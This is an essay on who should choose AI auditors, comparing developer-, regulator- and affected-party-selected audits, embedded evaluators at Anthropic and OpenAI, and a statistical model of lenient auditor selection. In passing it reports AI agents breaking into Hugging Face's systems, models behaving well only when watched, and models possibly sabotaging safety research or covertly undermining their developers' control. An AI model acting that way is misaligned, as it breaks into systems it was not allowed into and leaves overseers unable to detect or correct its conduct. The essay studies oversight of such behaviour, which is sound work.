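# Who should choose AI auditors: developers, regulators or the people affected

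## The three ways of choosing an auditor, and what could differ between them

An auditor of an AI system checks the system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated expectations, which may come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or the developer's own claims about its product. The auditor then reports to someone outside the team that built the system, such as a regulator, a buyer or the public. Audits now cover software that screens job applicants, programs that rank social media posts, and the large general-purpose models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The company being audited, a public authority or the people the system affects can choose the auditor.

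Companies also test their own systems, often with the same techniques auditors use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer's staff have insider access, but their statements lack the credibility of someone free of conflicts of interest, while outsiders may have that credibility but see too little to judge the risk. Staff also work to the company's timetable, and the paper describes pressure on safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Both audits and internal testing can include *verification* (confirming that a specific claim is true) and *evaluation* (measuring how a system or an organisation behaves). They differ in purpose, because an audit is meant to give other people grounds for relying on the result. A company that runs a safety test and keeps the result to itself has carried out an evaluation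 but has given outsiders no assurance.

### Three selectors

Audits are usually labelled first-party (by the company's own staff), second-party (by a contractor or business partner) or third-party (by an independent outsider). Researchers disagree about which label applies when the company hires the outsider. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) counts "ostensibly independent parties" engaged for the job as third-party auditors, while *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reserves the label for people with no contract with the company. When pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, funded an academic audit of its own code and marketed it as a third-party audit, many researchers objected in an open letter, noting that several pymetrics employees were among the audit's co-authors.

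It is clearer to classify an audit by its *selector*, the party that chooses the auditor. In a *developer-commissioned audit*, the selector is the audited party, whether it built the system or only uses it. HireVue, another candidate-screening company, commissioned such an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, which read HireVue's documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company. An audit required by law still belongs in this category if the audited party chooses the auditor. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) explains that under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms appoint their own auditors, who must meet legal criteria for independence.

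In a *regulator-appointed audit*, a public authority chooses or assigns the auditor. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, called a "skilled person" in the rules. The firm always pays for the review, but either the firm or the authority may appoint the expert, so only some of these reviews are regulator-appointed.

In an *affected-party-appointed audit*, people who are affected by a system but don't control it choose the auditor, either directly or through a body that represents them. For example, a French works council, the elected employee body in a company, can appoint an expert to examine software that the employer plans to introduce.

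Two other arrangements are easy to confuse with these. In the first, called *designation*, a state approves auditors as qualified, as a California law of September 2026 allows, but does not decide who hires them for a given job. In the second, an audit serves affected people who did not appoint the auditor. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that gathers pay data from rideshare drivers. The researchers won a grant for community-led audits and then approached a Colorado labour union as a partner. They designed the work with the union over many months, but the union had not sought them out and hired them. No one selects journalists who investigate an algorithm on their own initiative.

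Many authors agree that letting the developer choose the auditor creates a conflict of interest. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), for example, lists such conflicts as a source of risk. It proposes early access for auditors whom the model's provider has not selected, but leaves open who should select them.

### Six powers that usually come in a bundle

Choosing the auditor is one of several powers over an audit. The others are paying the auditor, setting the questions, guaranteeing access to evidence, controlling publication, and deciding whether to dismiss or rehire the auditor. Raji and colleagues compared thirteen audit schemes, from confectionery supply to nursing homes, and recorded selection and payment as a single item. The audited company chose and paid the auditor in nine schemes, the regulator did so in four, and affected people did so in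 none.

Companies can pay for audits without having any say in who carries them out. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies pay compulsory fees into a fund, whose administrator would select and pay the evaluators.

Power over an audit's questions is easy to overlook. According to Raji and colleagues, pymetrics helped to frame the questions for its own audit. When the criteria are vague, choosing the auditor can also mean choosing the standard. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), a study of audits of search results, warns that platforms then have an incentive to pick auditors according to the benchmarks those auditors use. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from authority over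 the computers, data, money and model access it needs. In a 2025 international test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Kenya was credited for this work, but others controlled the testing. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record does not show Kenyan researchers running the models.

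Who can dismiss an auditor matters separately from who pays, because an auditor can fear dismissal long after being paid. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for a body that would judge AI companies' accountability, bases its test of independence on who can remove a member and who pays them. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, is one example of separating the two. Meta funds the board through a trust, but a separate set of trustees must consent before anyone ends a board member's contract.

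A recent investigation shows how widely the powers can be split between different parties. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment from the company. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the review covered seven questions agreed in advance, METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The table compares this review with a hypothetical audit in which employees choose the expert.

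| Power | Invented audit of shift-scheduling software | METR's review at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | Employees, from a state-approved list | OpenAI decided whom to admit |
| Paying | Employer | No payment from OpenAI |
| Setting the questions | Employees | Seven questions, agreed in advance |
| Guaranteeing access | A court, if the employer refuses | OpenAI; no outside body to appeal to |
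| Controlling publication | Employees, within confidentiality rules | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Dismissing or rehiring | Employees | OpenAI decides whether to admit METR again |

Funding is the only item in the right-hand column that OpenAI did not influence. Someone who judged the review by its funding alone would call it independent and overlook most of what the company could still control.

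### Independence, access and findings

If the selector matters, the effect should show up in at least one of three places.

*Independence* is the hardest to observe, because it concerns what an auditor would have said under other circumstances. The most useful sign is *leniency*, a tendency to report a system as better than the evidence warrants. It can show up when a second examiner checks the same system, or when a system that passed later fails. Contracts, consulting fees and career histories show an auditor's ties. Terzis and colleagues wonder whether an accounting firm that also audits a platform's finances would hesitate to publish a negative report on the platform's recommendation software. Records of who is rehired after a negative report offer evidence of whether auditors fear dismissal.

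Each way of choosing an auditor could bias the audit differently. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, expect auditors selected by companies to be lenient in order to win the next job, and auditors appointed by public bodies to compete on quality. Their typology has no separate category for auditors from civil society. An expert appointed by employees might instead overstate the problems. Researchers who study expert witnesses call the tendency to favour the side that hired them *adversarial allegiance*. A fair test has to look for both leniency and overstatement.

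*Access* covers the documents, data, code, staff and systems an auditor may examine, and the power to enforce requests for them. It is the easiest of the three outcomes to record, because one can list what the auditor requested, what the audited party refused or delayed, and whether anybody compelled it to comply. Even an auditor with an official mandate may not get full access. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's Auditor General requested data about an algorithm used by the state's unemployment insurance agency. The agency depended on an outside software company for the data and failed to supply it in credible, complete and timely form, which delayed the audits that followed.

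Some authors treat access as part of independence. For example, Adan and colleagues say that evaluators must be practically able to run and repeat tests, and have the means to continue over time, for an evaluation to be independent. Considering access and independence separately makes it possible to notice when an auditor is free to speak but has seen little, or has seen everything but depends on the company for the next contract.

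*Findings* can mean the number of faults in the report, their accuracy, or their effect on decisions. Measuring accuracy requires a known truth to compare with, which is seldom available in real deployments. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, so they knew each one's true gap in average predictions between two groups of people and could measure the error in an automated auditor's estimate. Outside the laboratory, researchers can plant faults or ask a second expert to repeat the work. Effects on decisions have to be measured separately, by checking whether the developer repaired the fault, the employer changed its plan or the regulator acted.

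An audit that reports more faults is not necessarily better. Suppose 10 of a system's 100 components are faulty. One auditor flags 8 components, 7 of them faulty. Another flags 40, of which 9 are faulty and 31 work properly. The second auditor finds two more faults, but fewer than one in four of the flags are correct, and the developer must check all 40 components to find out which. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, therefore want auditors to report their detection rate and their false-flag rate together, since anyone can detect every fault by flagging everything.

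Reports may also differ because the auditors looked for different things. Deborah Raji, whose plan for outside audits appears in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), says internal audits tend to serve a system's intended users, such as a police department. Outside auditors often represent a group that the system affects. An auditor working for the police might confirm that a program matches faces quickly, and one working for residents might find that it misidentifies some of them more often than others. Both reports could be accurate, but a count of faults would make the residents' auditor look more thorough even though the two auditors were answering different questions.

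### Why a simple comparison can mislead

Comparing the results of audits grouped by who chose the auditor may not isolate the effect of that choice, because the selectors also differ in money, in access and in the cases they take on. A difference that seems to come from the selector may come from one of these other factors, a problem statisticians call *confounding*.

Goyal and colleagues show that resources can strongly affect an audit's result even when nobody has a motive to distort it. They varied how deeply an automated auditor could look into a model, how many queries it could make, and how much computing capacity it had. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than deep access for estimating unfairness between groups, but access to the model's internal layers was decisive for detecting a developer who passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. So if a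 regulator's auditors caught this deception and a developer's auditors missed it, both teams might be equally honest, and the difference might be that only the regulator's team could see the internal layers.

The choice of which cases to audit can distort a comparison just as badly. Among the thirteen schemes that Raji and colleagues surveyed, three of the four in which the regulator selected the auditor began with complaints or signs of risk, compared with only one of the six third-party schemes in which the audited company chose. Inspectors who follow up complaints will report more faults than inspectors who visit everyone, however good either group is. Employees may also be most inclined to call in an expert when they already suspect trouble. Groups with enough organisation and money to appoint an auditor are unlikely to be typical of the people whom AI systems affect.

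Some of these differences, though, are part of what is being compared. If the law gives a regulator's auditor stronger powers to demand data, then better access is part of what a society gets by letting the regulator choose. Holding access constant isolates the effect of selection on the auditor's judgement, while letting it vary compares whole arrangements as they would operate in practice. A policymaker may care more about the whole arrangement, but also needs the narrower result to know whether changing who chooses the auditor would achieve anything without a new right of access.

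No single kind of evidence overcomes all of these difficulties. Economic theory can show which incentives would push an auditor towards leniency, but its numbers depend on its assumptions. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an auditor appointed and paid by a third party finds and reports, on average, 93.0% of the faults that the audited system missed, against 83.7% for an otherwise identical auditor engaged by the audited company. The whole difference arises because they set the chance of reporting a detected fault at 1 for the first auditor and 0.9 for the second. They present these values as declared, not measured.

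Experiments that assign auditors at random avoid bias from which cases each auditor gets. But if an experiment changes both who selects the auditor and who pays, researchers cannot separate the two effects. Results from other industries also may not apply to AI. Data on company accounts and credit ratings cover many more decisions, and later restatements and defaults provide a partial check on accuracy, but firms seldom end up with one kind of auditor by chance. Works councils and environmental hearings provide actual cases in which affected people appoint experts. Researchers can see what those experts obtained and whether a decision changed, but they usually have no known truth to check the reports against. Disputes in which rival experts examine the same software allow comparison on a single system, but each side may have picked an expert who already agreed with it. Case studies of existing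 regimes describe who audits what but do not measure how well the audits work, a limit that Stein and colleagues acknowledge in their comparison of nine American regimes.

The record of AI evaluation is the most direct evidence, but it offers the least contrast between the three ways of choosing an auditor. Kalkar and colleagues find that the companies building the most capable systems still largely decide what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public learns.

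## How AI evaluators are chosen now, and what the record shows

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the first to commit his company, and on September 12 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Outside testers usually receive a finished model and a limited time to probe it. An *embedded evaluator* can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to the people making those decisions. By December both companies had chosen their evaluators and agreed terms with them. No public authority or representative of users or workers took part in the choice.

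### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Amodei's essay named METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, as an example of a suitable evaluator. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, for instance when a model behaves well only because it is being watched. It also says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

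The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) gives the most detailed account of the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, desks and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture details because evaluators also work with its competitors and architecture seldom bears on risk, but it may release them when they do. The six work under an enforceable contract and are walled off from the rest of METR.

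Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what an evaluator sees and must approve anything the evaluator publishes. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can demand that they remove certain kinds of information. The top level combines those publication rights with employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator there. Anthropic cannot veto a METR report, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance. Anthropic also decides what falls within those categories, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* points out. METR may tell readers what access and information it received.

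METR doesn't accept cash from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. Anthropic has been discussing trials in which METR and other nonprofits would pay for part of the embedded work themselves. Anthropic pays directly for a parallel project with the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. A firm with that much at stake in a partnership would struggle to meet Anthropic's own test of financial independence.

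Anthropic says it admits evaluators voluntarily. It could decline to renew METR's access after a damaging report, and METR would have no regulator to appeal to.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its protocols for them include "responsible disclosure periods" and cooling-off periods for conflicts of interest.

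The four have different jobs. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly undermine the company's control over them and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR sets its own priorities within the access agreed for that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is checking whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work. It is closer to internal testing than to an audit, although Goodfire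 will publish some of what it learns.

Transluce disclosed its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI pays neither Transluce nor its staff, but covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space. OpenAI also reviews and approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee is independent of the company's management but is part of OpenAI's own governance.

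| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | People OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment staff | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
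| What the evaluator can say about the limits | What access and information it received | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the point of working on site is to see such models. Transluce will have access to at least one, but the public will learn only about models already on the market. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee.

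Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo treats this right to explain its own limitations as essential to the deal.

These pilots are short, so OpenAI can stop using an evaluator by letting its pilot lapse, without having to dismiss it. Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while the terms of its next job are still undecided.

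### What company-chosen evaluators have published

Contracts show what a company could do to an evaluator, while published reports give some idea of whether evaluators hold back. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best test available because there have been several, under changing terms.

In May 2026 METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI taking over research and development. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from this was very low. METR wrote that it agreed only because other evidence had since appeared, and that it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. That evidence included a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic planned changes to its report in response. METR published its original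 review alongside an updated one, so readers could see what the first draft had got wrong.

A review of a different part of Anthropic's August report followed on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that they worked under the older terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. According to 春夏冬, METR accepted that the risk was low but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

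That review also provides rare evidence of what access adds. The private version of Anthropic's report included examples of worrying model behaviour and showed how the company's monitoring systems responded. After reading them, METR concluded that two routes by which a model might sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items. An equally independent reviewer with only the public version would have reached a milder conclusion.

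In November METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. This is an awkward finding for a company to get from an evaluator it chose, because crossing such a threshold means the company needs to take more care.

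This time Anthropic did use its power to redact. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that might help other developers move faster. It had the right to redact any non-public information, which went beyond the agreed categories in its October announcement. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

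The redactions prevent anyone else from checking whether METR was lenient, though they aren't evidence that it was. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers were very uncertain how to put it together. So readers rely on METR's judgement more than usual, while seeing less of what went into it.

The reviews are evidence against the simplest version of the worry about company-chosen auditors, that they will keep quiet to protect the relationship. METR has repeatedly told Anthropic in public that its reasoning was poor, but has agreed each time with its conclusion that the risk was low. The risk may have been low, but an evaluator that wanted to stay welcome might also criticise the methods and accept the conclusion. These explanations cannot be distinguished from the published record alone. That would require an evaluator not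 chosen by Anthropic to review the same evidence with the same access, which has not happened so far.

The record on other evaluators is thinner. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, reviewed the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's February report. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic gave SecureBio an unredacted copy and 110 pages of additional material, and answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio endorsed Anthropic's assessments. Anthropic held veto and redaction rights in this review too. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several AI companies, the participants provided their most capable internal models and decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

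Apollo Research publicly criticised OpenAI's handling of their AI safety pilot less than three weeks after announcing it, and before reporting any findings. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo thought OpenAI had narrowed the assessment too far. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating it as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite result. Despite its public criticism, Apollo has not received the missing data.

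### The critics, and the case for letting companies choose

SE Gyges, a newsletter author, made the most forceful criticism of the Anthropic arrangement a month before its terms were public. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also accepts free model use worth a great deal of money, and it has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands.

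Gyges also traces some of METR's funding through the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. This is the weakest part of the case. Gyges suspects that the grant-maker always meant the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof. The reviews METR published in October and November also count against the idea that it exists to praise developers it has ties to.

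Those reviews can't resolve Gyges's objection about power. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but Anthropic can send its evaluators home, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors, and Gyges expects METR's staff to know it. The objection would hold even if no METR employee knew anyone at Anthropic, and better disclosure of conflicts would not address it, because it concerns who can end the relationship.

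Critics of OpenAI's programme have focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts the team, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation goes far, which gives employees good reason not to try raising concerns quietly. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

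Mowshowitz takes a more favourable view of the choice itself. He thinks OpenAI picked four good evaluators and worthwhile questions when nobody was forcing it to do anything, but also failed to keep Altman's promise. The general argument for letting companies choose is similar. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and the companies know who they are. Evaluators will see trade secrets and material that could help criminals, so a company has reason to care who gets access. Companies can also act quickly. Anthropic had METR's team at work about a month after promising to do so, which is faster than a legislature could have created a body to appoint an evaluator.

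Speed is the strongest of these arguments for letting companies choose their evaluators. A company can give an evaluator immediate access today because it already owns everything the evaluator needs to see, and a regulator usually cannot. Scarce skill is a reason to use METR or Apollo, but a regulator could hire them too. Security is a reason to vet individuals, and OpenAI's agreement with Transluce shows that vetting can be a separate step. A company could keep the right to object to a particular person on security grounds while somebody else chose the organisation.

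More than 100 researchers and practitioners proposed improvements to these arrangements in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and several people who work for evaluators. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company they evaluate. They want each company to admit several organisations with different expertise and give them the same access as its own highly privileged staff, including private conversations with employees. They say redactions should be time-limited and protect only such things as intellectual property, privacy and security. They also want evaluators to have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an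 unflattering report.

Anthropic's terms with METR come close to the letter's standard on access, while OpenAI's fall well short. Neither company has yet offered a lasting solution for funding after a bad report. The signatories ask companies to choose independent evaluators and treat them properly, not to give up the choice. The five conditions give affected people no role in appointing evaluators, although the demand for differing viewpoints would leave room for one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds the concern that even good findings will achieve little if they do not influence decisions about what to build.

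### Audits that the law requires and the audited firm commissions

Two of the best-known laws on auditing algorithms require companies to be audited but let them choose the auditor.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. These companies choose their own auditors, and the Act tries to limit the resulting conflict of interest. An auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. It also may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, though until then it still has a reason to want to keep the client.

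The Act gives auditors a legal right to see the platform's relevant data, enter its premises and have their questions answered. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or justify not following them. It may cut confidential information from the published report, much as Anthropic and OpenAI can, but it must send the complete version to the regulators and give reasons for the cuts. Under OpenAI's arrangement, Transluce's full report goes to a committee of OpenAI's own foundation. European platforms thus choose their auditors but can't refuse them access or withhold the full report from regulators. This suggests that legislators could fix many of the problems with access and redaction at AI companies while still letting the companies choose their evaluators, though the evaluators would still have an incentive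 to be lenient.

Under the same law, the European Commission can also appoint outside experts and auditors to help it monitor a platform. Users have no part in choosing these auditors or the ones who carry out the annual audits.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The auditor cannot be anyone who helped develop the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must tell candidates that it uses the tool, but they have no say in who tests it or what else the auditor examines. A disabled applicant, for example, could not require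 the auditor to test how the software treats people with disabilities.

Compliance has been a greater problem than the quality of the audits. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. Nobody can tell from these counts how many employers broke the law, because the law lets employers judge whether their software influences decisions enough to be covered. An employer that gets a bad result can also reconsider whether it needed an audit, so the published audits may not be representative of the tools in use.

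In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed how New York City enforced the law. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They found more because they looked harder, not because city officials wanted to please a client, since both were public bodies with no fee to protect. Public appointment would protect auditors from commercial pressure, but it would not make them diligent or technically skilled.

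### Approving auditors, and assigning them

American states have mostly sought a middle way through designation, in which the state approves auditors and developers choose among them. California's SB 813 takes this approach with "independent verification organisations". Approval can keep out unqualified firms, and the threat of losing it may deter an auditor from signing off on something indefensible. But a developer can still pick the approved auditor most likely to be lenient. Credit rating agencies in the United States are officially registered too, and bond issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Approval also gives affected people no influence over a particular audit unless a law separately grants it.

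Having a public authority assign the auditor would go further, but the authority would also have to ensure that the auditor could get the necessary data. Michigan's Auditor General struggled to get data on the state's unemployment system despite having a public mandate and not depending on the audited agency for fees. The auditor had authority over the agency, but not over the software company that held the data. An auditor sent by a regulator to examine an employer's hiring software could run into the same obstacle, since the employer often rents the software and has never seen the code. METR, which has no legal powers, obtained far more from Anthropic because Anthropic wanted it to. An evaluator assigned to an unwilling developer would need an enforceable right to data from both the developer and its suppliers.

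Under the compulsory fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose, an administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, so a developer could no longer reward a lenient one with another contract or punish a strict one by hiring someone else. Evaluators would still have a client to please, but it would be the administrator, whose reputation would suffer if a system passed its evaluation and then caused harm. Small evaluators might also find it easier to enter the field, since they would not need a relationship with a large developer to get work.

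If the companies that pay the fees also appointed the fund's administrator, they would indirectly regain most of the control they had given up. People affected by AI systems would have a say only if the rules gave them seats on the administrator's board or a right to propose evaluators and questions. The fund would cover only payment and selection, so developers would keep their present control over access and redaction unless the law dealt with those as well.

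Anthropic supports the idea, though it would have to pay. According to 春夏冬, the company believes a fund with several contributors or government should eventually pay evaluators, and it pays Accenture directly because neither source exists yet. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

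## What economic theory predicts when the selector changes

A compulsory fund would take the choice of auditor away from the developer, as could a regulator or a workforce. Economic theory offers two reasons why this might change the reports. A selector can pick an auditor who is already inclined to agree with it, or give the auditor a reason to please it.

A developer can get a lenient audit without pressuring anyone, by picking an auditor known for leniency. That auditor may be honest and never think about the next contract. Once hired, an auditor may also try to please the developer, out of hope for repeat business, gratitude for the appointment or fear of dismissal. Picking and pleasing need different remedies. A ban on repeat contracts removes one motive to please but leaves the developer free to pick a lenient auditor. Drawing auditors by lot stops the picking, but an auditor whom the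 developer can dismiss still has a reason to please it.

### A worked example of picking

Suppose the law limits how hazardous an AI system may be, and an auditor reports how far a system is above or below the limit. Each report equals the true distance plus the auditor's bias. Biases follow a standard normal distribution, so they average zero and about two-thirds fall between −1 and +1. The system passes if the reported distance is below zero.

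If a system is one unit over the limit, an auditor wrongly clears it only if the auditor's bias is below −1, which is true of 15.9% of auditors. That is the error rate when someone assigns the auditor at random. If the developer instead sees the biases of five candidates and picks the most lenient, the system fails the audit only if all five have biases above −1. Each candidate has a 0.84134 chance of this, so the chance for all five is 0.84134⁵, or 0.4216. The developer's pick therefore clears the system 57.8% of the time.

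The same arithmetic applies when the people affected choose the auditor. If employees pick the strictest of five candidates to examine a system that is one unit *under* the limit, the auditor wrongly fails it 57.8% of the time.

| How the auditor is chosen | Clears a system one unit over the limit | Fails a system one unit under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Developer picks the most lenient of five | 57.8% | 0.01% |
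| Affected party picks the strictest of five | 0.01% | 57.8% |

In the table, a developer's pick fails a safe system only once in 10,000 times, because all five candidates would need biases above +1. A bad report from the developer's auditor is therefore strong evidence of a hazard, and a clean report from the employees' auditor is strong evidence of safety. A clean report from the developer's auditor is much weaker evidence. If half of all systems were one unit over the limit and half one unit under, a system that received one would still have a 37% chance of being over, compared with 16% if the auditor had been randomly assigned. Nothing in the record shows that Anthropic chose METR for leniency, but a reader who suspected it should take METR's criticisms more seriously than its agreement that the risk was low.

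The developer gets the hazardous system cleared 29% of the time when it can choose between two auditors, and 82% of the time when it can choose among ten. Having more auditors, which most people who want better AI auditing favor, also gives a developer more chance of finding a lenient one.

### When selectors cannot see bias

No selector can observe bias directly, but many can guess at it. American lawyers predict an expert witness's opinion from past cases, publications, professional ties and word of mouth, according to Robertson's *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* (2014). He cites a study of doctors who often testify about birth injuries, which found that only 21% divided their work roughly evenly between plaintiffs and defendants.

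Suppose the developer sees only each candidate's track record, which equals the auditor's bias plus random noise with the same variance. If the developer picks the candidate with the most lenient record, that auditor clears the hazardous system about 41% of the time. With no information, the figure falls to 15.9%. AI evaluators have short track records, so developers may find it hard to predict their judgments now, but each published review makes prediction easier.

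A selector that knows nothing about the candidates can still consult several experts and show only the most favourable opinion, a practice that Gelbach (2014), in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, calls expert mining. A developer that commissioned five reports and published the mildest would get the hazardous system cleared 57.8% of the time, the same rate as if it had known every auditor's bias in advance. Robertson doubts that litigants do this often, because each new expert needs many expensive hours to learn the case. He contrasts this with a soil test, which an expert can repeat for almost nothing. An automated audit of an AI model is closer to the soil test. Forcing developers to disclose every audit they commissioned would expose mining, but it would not stop a developer from picking a favourable auditor the first time.

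The results are worse if auditors also want to please the developer. If every auditor skews the report by half a unit in the developer's favour, a randomly assigned auditor clears the hazardous system 30.9% of the time, while the auditor the developer picks clears it 84.2% of the time. The half-unit figure is invented, but researchers have tried to measure the real effect in experiments.

### Who should order a credit rating

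The selector can matter even if auditors are unbiased and don't want to please anyone. In *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2016) model an agency that rates a firm for investors, who use the rating to decide whether to finance it. The rating is more accurate if the agency works harder, but nobody else can observe its effort. They work out the best way to pay the agency when the firm orders the rating, when investors do, and when a planner does on society's behalf.

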